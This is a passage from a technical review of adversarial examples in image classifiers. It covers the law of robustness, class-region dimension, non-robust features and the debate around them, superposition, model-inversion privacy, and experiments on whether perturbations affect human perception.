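1. Take any one function with Lipschitz constant L. Because of concentration, its values on random inputs cluster around their average. It can't often be near +1 and also often be near −1, so one of these has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. To fit n random labels, the function has to take both values many times. The chance that it does so is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
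3. A model with N parameters can represent roughly exp(N) noticeably different functions. The chance that at least one of them fits is at most about exp(N − nd/L²), which is tiny unless N is at least nd/L².

The bound is close to the best possible. Placing a rounded bump of the right height at each training example fits any labels smoothly. Each bump takes d numbers for its position and one for its height, so n(d + 1) parameters in all.

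Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. They replace the 784 pixels with an "effective dimension" of between 15 and 150, because digits vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. By the law, a robust network would then need one to ten million parameters. The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, while the robust networks of the time had at most about a billion. They call these comparisons highly speculative.

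The law makes size necessary for smoothness but not sufficient. Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-28-10, with about 36 million parameters. That is far more than n·d, which is one million if the effective dimension is 20, yet the network's robust accuracy is 0%. The law also does not apply directly to robust accuracy on new images, since it relates the fit on training examples to the steepest slope anywhere in the input space.

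A model can avoid the requirement by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that early stopping may do this, which would agree with Rice and colleagues' finding that early stopping improves robust accuracy. Without label noise the proof fails, because the model might be able to represent a smooth, perfectly accurate function. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating hard-to-classify images as a kind of noise, but the theorem doesn't show that such images can be treated this way.

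The bound also depends on what is assumed about the inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a weaker bound, √(n/N), for arbitrary distributions, so a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough in some cases. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that Das and colleagues have extended the law from squared error to a family of losses that includes the common ones for classification.

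### The region that a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues argue that earlier work looked at the wrong dimension. The number of pixels is fixed, and natural images vary in few directions. They study the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call its perceptual manifold:

{x in [0, 1]ᵈ : p(c | x) > 0.9},

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives class c. To collect samples from this region, they:

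1. start from an image of uniform random noise
2. compute the gradient of ln p(c | x) with respect to the image
3. move the image a short way along the gradient and clip its values to the range from 0 to 1
4. repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability exceeds 0.9.

They estimate the dimension of the region from up to a million samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_d of the samples along their principal directions:

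(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give only 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. When the dimension is high, these distances are almost equal and the method needs far more samples than anyone can collect, so it gives only a lower bound for the networks.

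| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Class region, ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Class region, CLIP with 32 × 32 images | about 2,650 | at least 412 |
| Class region, most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The ordinary network's region thus extends in nearly all of the 3,072 possible directions. At 224 × 224 pixels, the participation ratio was over 130,000 for an ordinary ImageNet network, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP's regions were as large, and its region for a meaningless string of letters had about the same dimension as its region for "a photo of a bedroom". The samples looked like noise to people.

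Salvatore and colleagues call this difference between networks and people "exponential misalignment" because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. They propose that this misalignment causes adversarial examples. If the network's "cat" region fills most of the image space, every photograph of a dog must be close to it.

### Distance to an ellipsoid

They make this precise with a simple model, in which the class region is an ellipsoid with k dimensions, placed at random in a space of d dimensions. The expected squared ℓ2 distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

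(d − k)/6 + max(0, √(k/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The number 1/6 is the variance of the difference between two random values, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the d − k directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, the distance can't shrink, so each direction adds 1/6. In the other k directions, only the part of the distance beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts.

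For CIFAR-10, a low-dimensional ellipsoid has a squared distance of about 500, roughly the same as between two random images. In their simulation, with radii between 6 and 30, this falls to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions. (The formula gives about 11, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the largest perturbation allowed at 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. So even in the full-dimensional case, the model doesn't predict that attacks within the usual budget succeed. High dimension makes short distances possible, but whether they occur also depends heavily on the region's radii. A ball of radius 0.1 has all 3,072 dimensions but is still more than 22 away from a typical random image.

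### The 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues tested whether more robust networks have class regions of lower dimension, and whether regions of lower dimension are farther from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The average participation ratio, a measure of dimension, fell from about 3,060 in the ordinary network to about 250 in the most robust ones, while the squared distance from a random image rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from photographs followed the same pattern but were slightly shorter. ImageNet networks also showed both trends.

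A few samples from the most robust networks were recognisable. A network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced images of a horse, a dog and a deer from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Most samples from robust networks still looked like noise, and the main directions in which they varied matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

Strictly speaking, a class region has all 3,072 dimensions, even in the most robust network, because a network's probabilities vary continuously and the region therefore contains a small ball around each of its images. Networks differ in how evenly the samples spread over those directions, which depends partly on how the researchers collect them.

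The starting noise strongly affects the measured dimension. A million images of uniform noise have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the ordinary network's samples, apparently because the search stopped while its images were still nearly the noise it began with. For such a network, a high measured dimension and a short distance are largely the same finding, because both result when a small change to noise produces any class the attacker wants. The method itself therefore produces part of the correlation between dimension and distance.

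The threshold also affects ordinary and robust networks differently. On photographs that they classify correctly, ordinary networks often give a probability of at least 95%, but robust networks typically give 60% to 70%. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes many photographs of cats that a robust network classifies correctly, which could reduce the measured dimension for reasons unrelated to attacks. Some robust networks also needed a modified search, with momentum or added noise, and the search failed for two combinations of network and class.

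Classes within a single network can depart widely from the trend. The network that Wong and colleagues trained with one-step attacks has a robust accuracy of 43.21%, but its participation ratios range from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Evidently, a network can become considerably more robust while some of its class regions still spread in nearly every direction.

An earlier study found a correlation in the opposite direction. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched random flat slices of the image space for images that the network classified confidently. If a slice with only a few dimensions contains such images, the class region must extend in most of the remaining directions. The study also found class regions with more than 3,000 dimensions on CIFAR-10, but networks with higher-dimensional regions were generally more accurate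 and more robust to random noise, blur and similar corruptions. Fort and Ganguli worked on both studies.

The two results can both be true, since resistance to random noise differs from resistance to an attacker, and the studies measured dimension in different ways. Together they show that a lower dimension isn't always better. Nobody trained any of the 18 networks specifically to reduce the dimension of its class regions, so adversarial training may make networks robust and change the shape of these regions as a side effect. To test the causal claim, researchers would have to reduce the dimension by some other means and check whether robust accuracy rises.

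## Predictive patterns that people do not notice, from 2019

Earlier explanations mostly treated adversarial perturbations as meaningless noise that exploits a weakness in the network, such as near-linearity, overfitting or rare errors in a high-dimensional space. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that perturbations often contain real patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the class of ordinary images. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favour a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

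### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With E for the average over images and S for the set of allowed perturbations, Ilyas and colleagues define three terms:

- A feature is useful if it is correlated with the label: E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.
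- It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation of each image: E[min over δ in S of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.
- It is useful but non-robust if it is useful on ordinary images and an attacker can remove or reverse the correlation.

The artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, and it contains both kinds. The strong feature has a correlation of 0.90 with the label, and an attacker can lower this only to 0.84. The average of the weak features, rescaled to variance 1, has a correlation of 0.95, but the attacker can change this to −0.95.

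A feature can be non-robust just because it varies on a small scale. Suppose two independent measurements separate the classes equally well. One has class averages of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the other has class averages of 0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, giving weights of 1 and 10. It is right 92% of the time, but an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.20 moves an average example to the decision boundary.

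For data of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training with a small budget acts roughly as if each variance v had grown to

v/2 + c + √(cv + v²/4),

where c increases with the budget. If c is 0.1, the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. The distance to the boundary rises to 0.82, and accuracy falls to 86%. The classifier has given up most of a perfectly good signal because the attacker can change it cheaply.

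### A dataset with only robust features

If networks are vulnerable because of non-robust features in the data, then removing those features should make ordinary training produce a robust network. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to select them:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Let g(x) be the values in its last layer before the class scores.
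2. For each training image x, start from another training image chosen at random.
3. Change the pixels of that second image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until its values in that layer are close to g(x).
4. Give the result the label of x.

The new image matches x in the features that the robust network uses. Its other features come from the random starting image, so they are unrelated to the label. The researchers then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified CIFAR-10 images.

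| Training | Unaltered images | Attack at ℓ2 0.25 | Attack at ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave a moderately robust network, and up to 2,500 steps of PGD barely lowered its measured robustness. Training on images rebuilt with an ordinary network gave almost no robustness, so the rebuilding procedure was not responsible. The effect also appeared when the new network had a different architecture, which makes it unlikely that the images merely encoded the first network's weights.

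Changing only the images reduced the network's vulnerability, so the architecture and the ordinary training method don't make vulnerability unavoidable. The experiment still relied on adversarial training, which produced the network that selected the features. It also doesn't identify what the procedure removed, because the rebuilt images differ from the originals in many ways. At a budget of 0.25, the new network's robust accuracy fell from 62.49% on rebuilt test images to about 48% on the original photographs.

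### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class.
3. Use PGD to find a perturbation, with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, that makes the network predict the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class.
5. Train a new network, in the ordinary way, on the altered images and their new labels.
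6. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In one version of the dataset, the target class was random. In the other, it was always the next class on the list, so every label looks wrong to a person. For example, every picture of a cat was labelled "deer" and every picture of a dog was labelled "frog".

| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
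| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network gave 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images their true class. Guessing would score 10%, and a network that had learned what people see in the second dataset would score close to 0%, because it would call every real cat a deer. The new network gave only 16.2% of the test images the class that the visible content of its training images would suggest.

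Only the perturbations could have taught the new network to recognise deer. Its training images labelled "deer" were photographs of cats, altered so that the first network predicted "deer". If the alterations had exploited some quirk of the first network, the new network would have learned a pattern that real deer don't have, and it would have failed on photographs of deer. Its success means that the perturbations contained patterns found in real deer.

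As a check, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, whose predictions rarely change under such small perturbations. A network trained on the next-class version then classified only 5.8% of test images correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class. As expected, it learned from the visible objects because the perturbations contained no useful patterns.

### An explanation of transfer

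Useful patterns are in the data, so different networks trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses such a pattern will mislead every network that learned it. This explains why adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, as Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013. Such transfer is hard to explain if each network has only its own accidental errors.

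Ilyas and colleagues also tested a prediction of this explanation on five architectures. They trained each one on the next-class dataset, made with a ResNet-50, and separately measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. As predicted, the architectures that learned most from the perturbations were also fooled most often. However, five architectures are a small sample, and some other similarity to the ResNet-50 could affect both measurements.

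### Leaked features and leaked predictions

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper. According to the overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), two initially sceptical commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently replicated the relabelling experiment. The disagreement was over how to interpret the result.

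*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) notes that a small perturbation can also slightly strengthen a robust feature. When labels are random, robust features are initially unrelated to them, so even a slight change towards the assigned class creates a correlation that a network can learn. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten robust features alone. With the random-target dataset, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images, so some of the 63.3% may not come from non-robust features. With the next-class dataset, it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. In that dataset, the robust features are strongly correlated with the wrong class and a small perturbation can't reverse this, so the 43.7% is stronger evidence that networks can generalise from non-robust features.

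*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, had it label the training images and kept only the 18,768 it mislabelled. A new network trained only on these images, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Even a network trained on pictures of clothing, labelled by a network trained only on handwritten digits, classified digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace concluded that such experiments are a form of distillation, in which the labels carry information about the network that produced them.

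In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted the comparison and argued that it supports their case. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and the next network can learn from this mistake that a green background is a real, if imperfect, clue to a frog. The first network can pass on useful features only if it relies on some. Wallace's experiment also differs from theirs in that its images already contained whatever caused the mistake. The next-class rule assigned labels without regard to such clues, so the perturbation had to supply them.

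### Adversarial examples without useful features

The most important reply showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing worth learning. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations that would mislead one network f and no others. He trained ten more networks f₁ to f₁₀ with the same architecture and used PGD to minimise

L(f, x + δ, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, true class).

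The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten networks' predictions correct. Any pattern typical of the target class would raise the second term, because the ten networks would respond to it too. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with these perturbations. The table shows his results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's method |
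|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the altered images predicts the true class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Same network predicts the next class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

His perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time but hardly ever transferred to other networks, even one outside the ten. A network trained on the perturbed images learned only to associate their visible content with the wrong labels. So both useful features and errors specific to one network can produce adversarial examples, on the same images and with the same limit on perturbation size.

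His results for ordinary PGD also qualify the original finding. At this budget, the new network followed the visible content more often than the hidden pattern, 40.4% against 23.7%, whereas the network in the original experiment followed the hidden pattern more often, 43.7% against 16.2%. Networks can learn non-robust features when robust ones indicate a different label, but which they follow more often depends on the set-up.

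Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argued, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a classifier that uses overall brightness withstands ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels changed its prediction on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. To fit the wrong labels, its output had to change sharply between nearly identical images. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

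He would not use the formal definition of a non-robust feature for this argument because he considers it vacuous. For any robust feature, one can construct another that agrees with it on all the data but behaves differently very close to the data, and the definition counts this new feature as useful and non-robust. Goh made a related point about features that combine a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile one. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows such features but replied that such features could not explain their experimental result. If PGD had flipped only the useless part, the useful part would have taught the new network the wrong class, and the network could not have scored 43.7%.

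Engstrom and colleagues said their thesis was that fixing networks' errors will not be enough, because accurate networks will still rely on fragile patterns. They said they had never meant that all adversarial examples are features, or that the dataset alone is to blame. They welcomed the finding that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer, since perturbations without useful features should not transfer.

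The exchange thus established that standard attacks often exploit patterns that predict the class in ordinary images, but not what share of a typical perturbation's effect comes from them. Later papers accept both kinds of adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), for instance, separates those that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs". *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea to medical scans, while *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites an argument by Li and colleagues that non-robust features are useful only for networks trained on labels.

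### Shapes in averaged perturbations

Ilyas and colleagues described non-robust features as incomprehensible to people. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Menn, Feng and colleagues suspected that recognisable shapes are present but hidden by noise that differs from network to network. They took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and attacked each one on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies per network. Averaging the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph cancelled much of the noise and left outlines of, for example, a shark or a frog.

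People saw only the averaged perturbations, amplified to make them visible, and were asked which of the 20 classes each photograph had come from. For an attack similar to PGD, they were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A network not used in the averaging was right 56.0% of the time on the averaged perturbations and 5.5% of the time on perturbations made for a single network.

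The shapes were mostly negatives of the object in the photograph, so adding them reduced the contrast of the parts that identify it. With every pixel value changed by 0.02, or about five brightness steps, averaged perturbations lowered the mean accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while perturbations from a single network lowered it only to 63.3%. Accuracy was 32% to 37%, depending on the attack, when the averaged perturbation was restricted to the object's outline and interior, and 61% to 69% when it was restricted to the background.

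These results suggest that part of what transfers between networks is something people can recognise. But averaging keeps only what the networks have in common, so it would also remove perturbations like Nakkiran's, and it can't show that a perturbation made for one network works mainly through the hidden shape. The shapes also came from attacks that accepted any wrong class and mostly weakened the original object, whereas the perturbations in the relabelling experiment had to contain patterns of a different class.

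### More features than dimensions

Another hypothesis looks for the cause in how networks store features, whether or not the features are fragile in themselves. Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Each feature gets a direction vⱼ in the layer, and these directions can't all be at right angles. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i, and each direction has length 1, reading off feature j gives

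aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all i other than j.

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are active in any one image, but an attacker can activate many at once.

For example, suppose a network has to store the evidence for four classes, A to D, in two numbers. It stores A − C and B − D, and uses these as its scores for A and B. An input with 0.8 of evidence for A, 0.5 for B and none for the others gives scores of 0.8 and 0.5, so the network correctly chooses A. An attacker lowers A by 0.12 and raises B and C by 0.12 each. A still has the most evidence, at 0.68 against 0.62 for B, but the stored numbers are 0.56 and 0.62, so the network chooses B. The mistake depends on the change to C, which is irrelevant to whether A or B is correct. On this account, perturbations look like noise because they alter many unrelated features.

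Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks trained to reconstruct 100 features from only 20 units. Making the features rarer increased superposition, meaning that the networks stored more features in the same units, and this mostly made them more vulnerable. The effect also ran in the other direction, since adversarial training, which makes networks less vulnerable, reduced superposition.

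Nobody has a way to vary superposition directly in a large image network, so for ResNet-18 Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. They measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's values from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. The reconstruction error was lower for more robust networks, which suggests less superposition. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) objects that nobody has tested whether something else affects this error.

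*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this result with the 2019 work. It argues that adversarial training makes a network stop using non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition. If so, the reduced superposition could be a by-product of dropping those features rather than the cause of the network's robustness.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran a more detailed test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, the correct class is the one with the most evidence in the input, so they could recompute it after every perturbation and count only genuine errors. They calculated the best ℓ2 perturbation in advance from the directions in which a network stored the classes. PGD found nearly the same perturbation, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1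 means identical directions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each perturbation budget produced no adversarial examples.

The task also suggests why attacks made for one network can fool another. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% of attacks transferred.

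Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on real images, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They checked how well the overlaps between class directions in that layer predicted how an attack affected classes other than the original and the target.

| Dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes | Clean accuracy | Correlation between prediction and attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
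| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

The prediction works best when the network represents its classes in few dimensions, which can happen even without a narrow layer. In networks without one, strong weight decay left 95% of the variation in six to nine dimensions, and the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.79. With a two-dimensional layer, some of the agreement is automatic. All ten scores depend on the same two numbers, so any attack that raises the target above the original class has to move those numbers in roughly the predicted direction. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, where the final layer had room for every class. Interference in earlier layers might explain those attacks, but the experiment didn't measure it. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

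### Non-robust features and leaked training data

If non-robust features look like noise to people, a network that relies on them may reveal less about the pictures it was trained on. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) tested this on face recognition in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*. In a model inversion attack, someone with full access to a network searches for images that it confidently assigns to a particular person, to try to recover that person's face. The researchers counted a reconstruction as successful if a separate network recognised the person in it.

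Several existing defences reduce this leakage, supposedly by making the network depend less on its training images. Torp and colleagues found that these defences made networks easier to fool with adversarial examples, and that robust accuracy closely predicted leakage (R² = 0.95). They then reversed adversarial training, adding updates that discouraged a ResNet-152 from using robust features. The share of successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%.

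The reversed training is an intervention, so it gives better evidence of causation than the correlation does. But the researchers infer reliance on non-robust features from a network's vulnerability, and Nakkiran's examples show that a network can be vulnerable for other reasons. The attacks also use gradients to search for faces, so a failed reconstruction doesn't prove that the information is absent, just as a failed adversarial attack doesn't prove robustness. The study still suggests that adversarial training has a drawback besides lower clean accuracy, because a network that relies on features people recognise may make its training images easier to reconstruct.

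## Small norms and human perception, from 2018

Tests that use an ε-ball assume that no perturbation inside it changes what people see, and the idea of non-robust features assumes that people hardly respond to such perturbations. Since 2018, researchers have checked both assumptions in experiments with people. They have found that norms are a crude substitute for human judgement, and that people respond to perturbations made for networks, but far less than networks do.

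### Where norms and perception disagree

A person can notice a perturbation and still see the same object. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured how often people notice. They showed 330 people photographs of birds, at 224 × 224 pixels, and asked whether each one contained a perturbation. The participants almost always missed perturbations of 1/255, but spotted those of 4/255 more than half the time and those of 8/255 over 80% of the time. They had seen examples beforehand and were looking for changes, so casual viewers would probably notice fewer. The standard budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, and these results show that people can see a perturbation of that size in larger photographs.

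A fair test depends more on whether the image's class changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call a distance aligned with human judgement if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, choosing the nearest labelled example would classify every image correctly, even with only one example per class. Finding an aligned distance is therefore as hard as image recognition, and simple norms are far from aligned.

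A harmless change can have a very large norm. If the left half of a CIFAR-sized picture is black and the right half is white, moving the edge one pixel to the left changes 32 pixels, or 96 values, from 0 to 1. The two pictures look the same to a person, but the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 1, about 32 times the usual budget, and an ℓ2 norm of √96 ≈ 9.8, about 20 times the usual budget.

A perturbation with a small norm can also change what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a perturbation of ℓ2 length 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A network robust to every perturbation of this length would still classify the pineapple as a goldfinch.

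### Digits that change class within the budget

Goodfellow had preferred ℓ∞ for MNIST because the closest digits of different classes in his comparison were 0.76 apart. But an altered digit doesn't have to match anything in the dataset. For each of 100 test digits, Tramèr and colleagues looked for the most similar training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the test digit to resemble it within the perturbation limit. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits.

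The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new digit. At ε = 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, 21% of the automatic alterations and 26% of the manual ones succeeded. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

These images expose a weakness in one of the certified defences. Its designers had proved that their network gives at least 87% of test digits their original label under any perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 50 digits altered by hand within that limit, its label matched people's only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the altered picture shows a different digit. Adversarial training had a similar effect. On the digits that people relabelled at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a PGD-trained network never did.

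Ordinary test digits don't reveal this fault, because they are so uniform that crude clues are enough to classify them. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST even after perturbations of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

Photographs usually keep their class at the standard budgets, but not by a large margin. Tramèr and colleagues cite an attack in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class. They also report that Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images at 25/255. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some CIFAR-10 images lost their class even at 8/255.

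*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) makes a similar observation about CIFAR-100. It argues that the attack on the multi-resolution network Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024 used perturbations well above the allowed limit. With the limit enforced, the network kept an accuracy of more than 20% in preliminary results, and fairly often the perturbations that still fooled it also changed what people saw.

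### Do adversarial examples work on people?

An attack on people has to rely on transfer, because nobody can compute the gradient of a brain. Elsayed and colleagues blurred each network's input towards the edges, as the eye does, and computed perturbations that misled ten networks at once. Their 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then saw flashing patterns that interrupted further processing, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations, at ε = 32/255, were visible but too small to change the class for someone with time to look.

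Any visible noise might cause mistakes in such brief glimpses, so as a control the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. This left it just as strong but almost harmless to networks. People's error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright version, according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which also describes this experiment.

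In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, a participant sorting cats from dogs might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". Participants chose the targeted class more often than chance for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbations did more than degrade the image.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used budgets of 2/255 to 16/255. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In the experiment that best rules out other explanations, one version had a perturbation towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck", while the photograph showed neither. People chose the version that looked more like a cat in some trials and more like a truck in others. If they had merely preferred the cleaner picture, they would have chosen the same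 version in both kinds of trial.

With perturbations of up to 2/255, people chose the version that the networks predicted on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. The human bias grew with the perturbation limit but averaged only about six points above chance. When people classified single images, they made few errors even at 16/255.

These experiments show that human vision responds to some of the same patterns as networks, which fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations often contain real regularities of images. They don't show that people share the networks' weakness. A network classifies a perturbed photograph of a dog as a cat, whereas a person still sees a dog and only slightly favours one of two nearly identical pictures. A perturbation designed for human vision might work much better than one transferred from networks, but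 nobody knows how to make one.

Earlier experiments with more obvious alterations gave conflicting results. In 2019 Zhou and Firestone argued in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can predict which labels a machine will give to such images, including patterns that look like television static. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that much of the agreement came from educated guesses based on features such as colour, and from the short list of answers people could choose from. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance.

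### Gradients that people can recognise

The input gradient of an ordinary network looks like noise, but Tsipras and colleagues found in 2018 that the gradient of an adversarially trained network follows edges and other recognisable parts of the object. Linear models suggest an explanation, because their gradient is proportional to their weights and adversarial training removes the weight from pixels only weakly related to the class.

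Perturbations made for robust networks look meaningful too. An attacker who is allowed large perturbations has to add visible features of another class, and Tramèr and colleagues note that perturbations of 32/255 can gradually turn an image of one CIFAR-10 class into an image of another.

Other evidence comes from people's choices and from brain activity. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such studies. In one from 2020, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte made images that a robust and an ordinary network classified differently, and people's classifications tended to match the robust network's. Other groups used networks to design images that would change the activity of neurons in monkeys, and robust networks gave them stronger control. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified,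 but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) compared models of human brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, and found that only the models built on robust networks matched the directions in which the brain's responses vary.

### Robust networks with different categories

Two systems can share some sensitivities and still draw the boundaries between classes in different places. Reznik and colleagues tested this by making pictures on which robust ImageNet networks disagree:

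1. Choose two robust networks and a different target class for each, such as "lion" and "race car".
2. Generate a picture with BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic image.
3. Adjust the numbers until each classifier gives its own target class a high probability.
4. Ask people which of the two classes the picture shows.

With four networks and eight classes, this gave 1,008 pictures. Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each picture. A person's answer matched the majority view of the other nine about 86% of the time. The table compares people's answers with each network's, using only the pictures made to have that network disagree with another.

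| Network | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 4/255 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |

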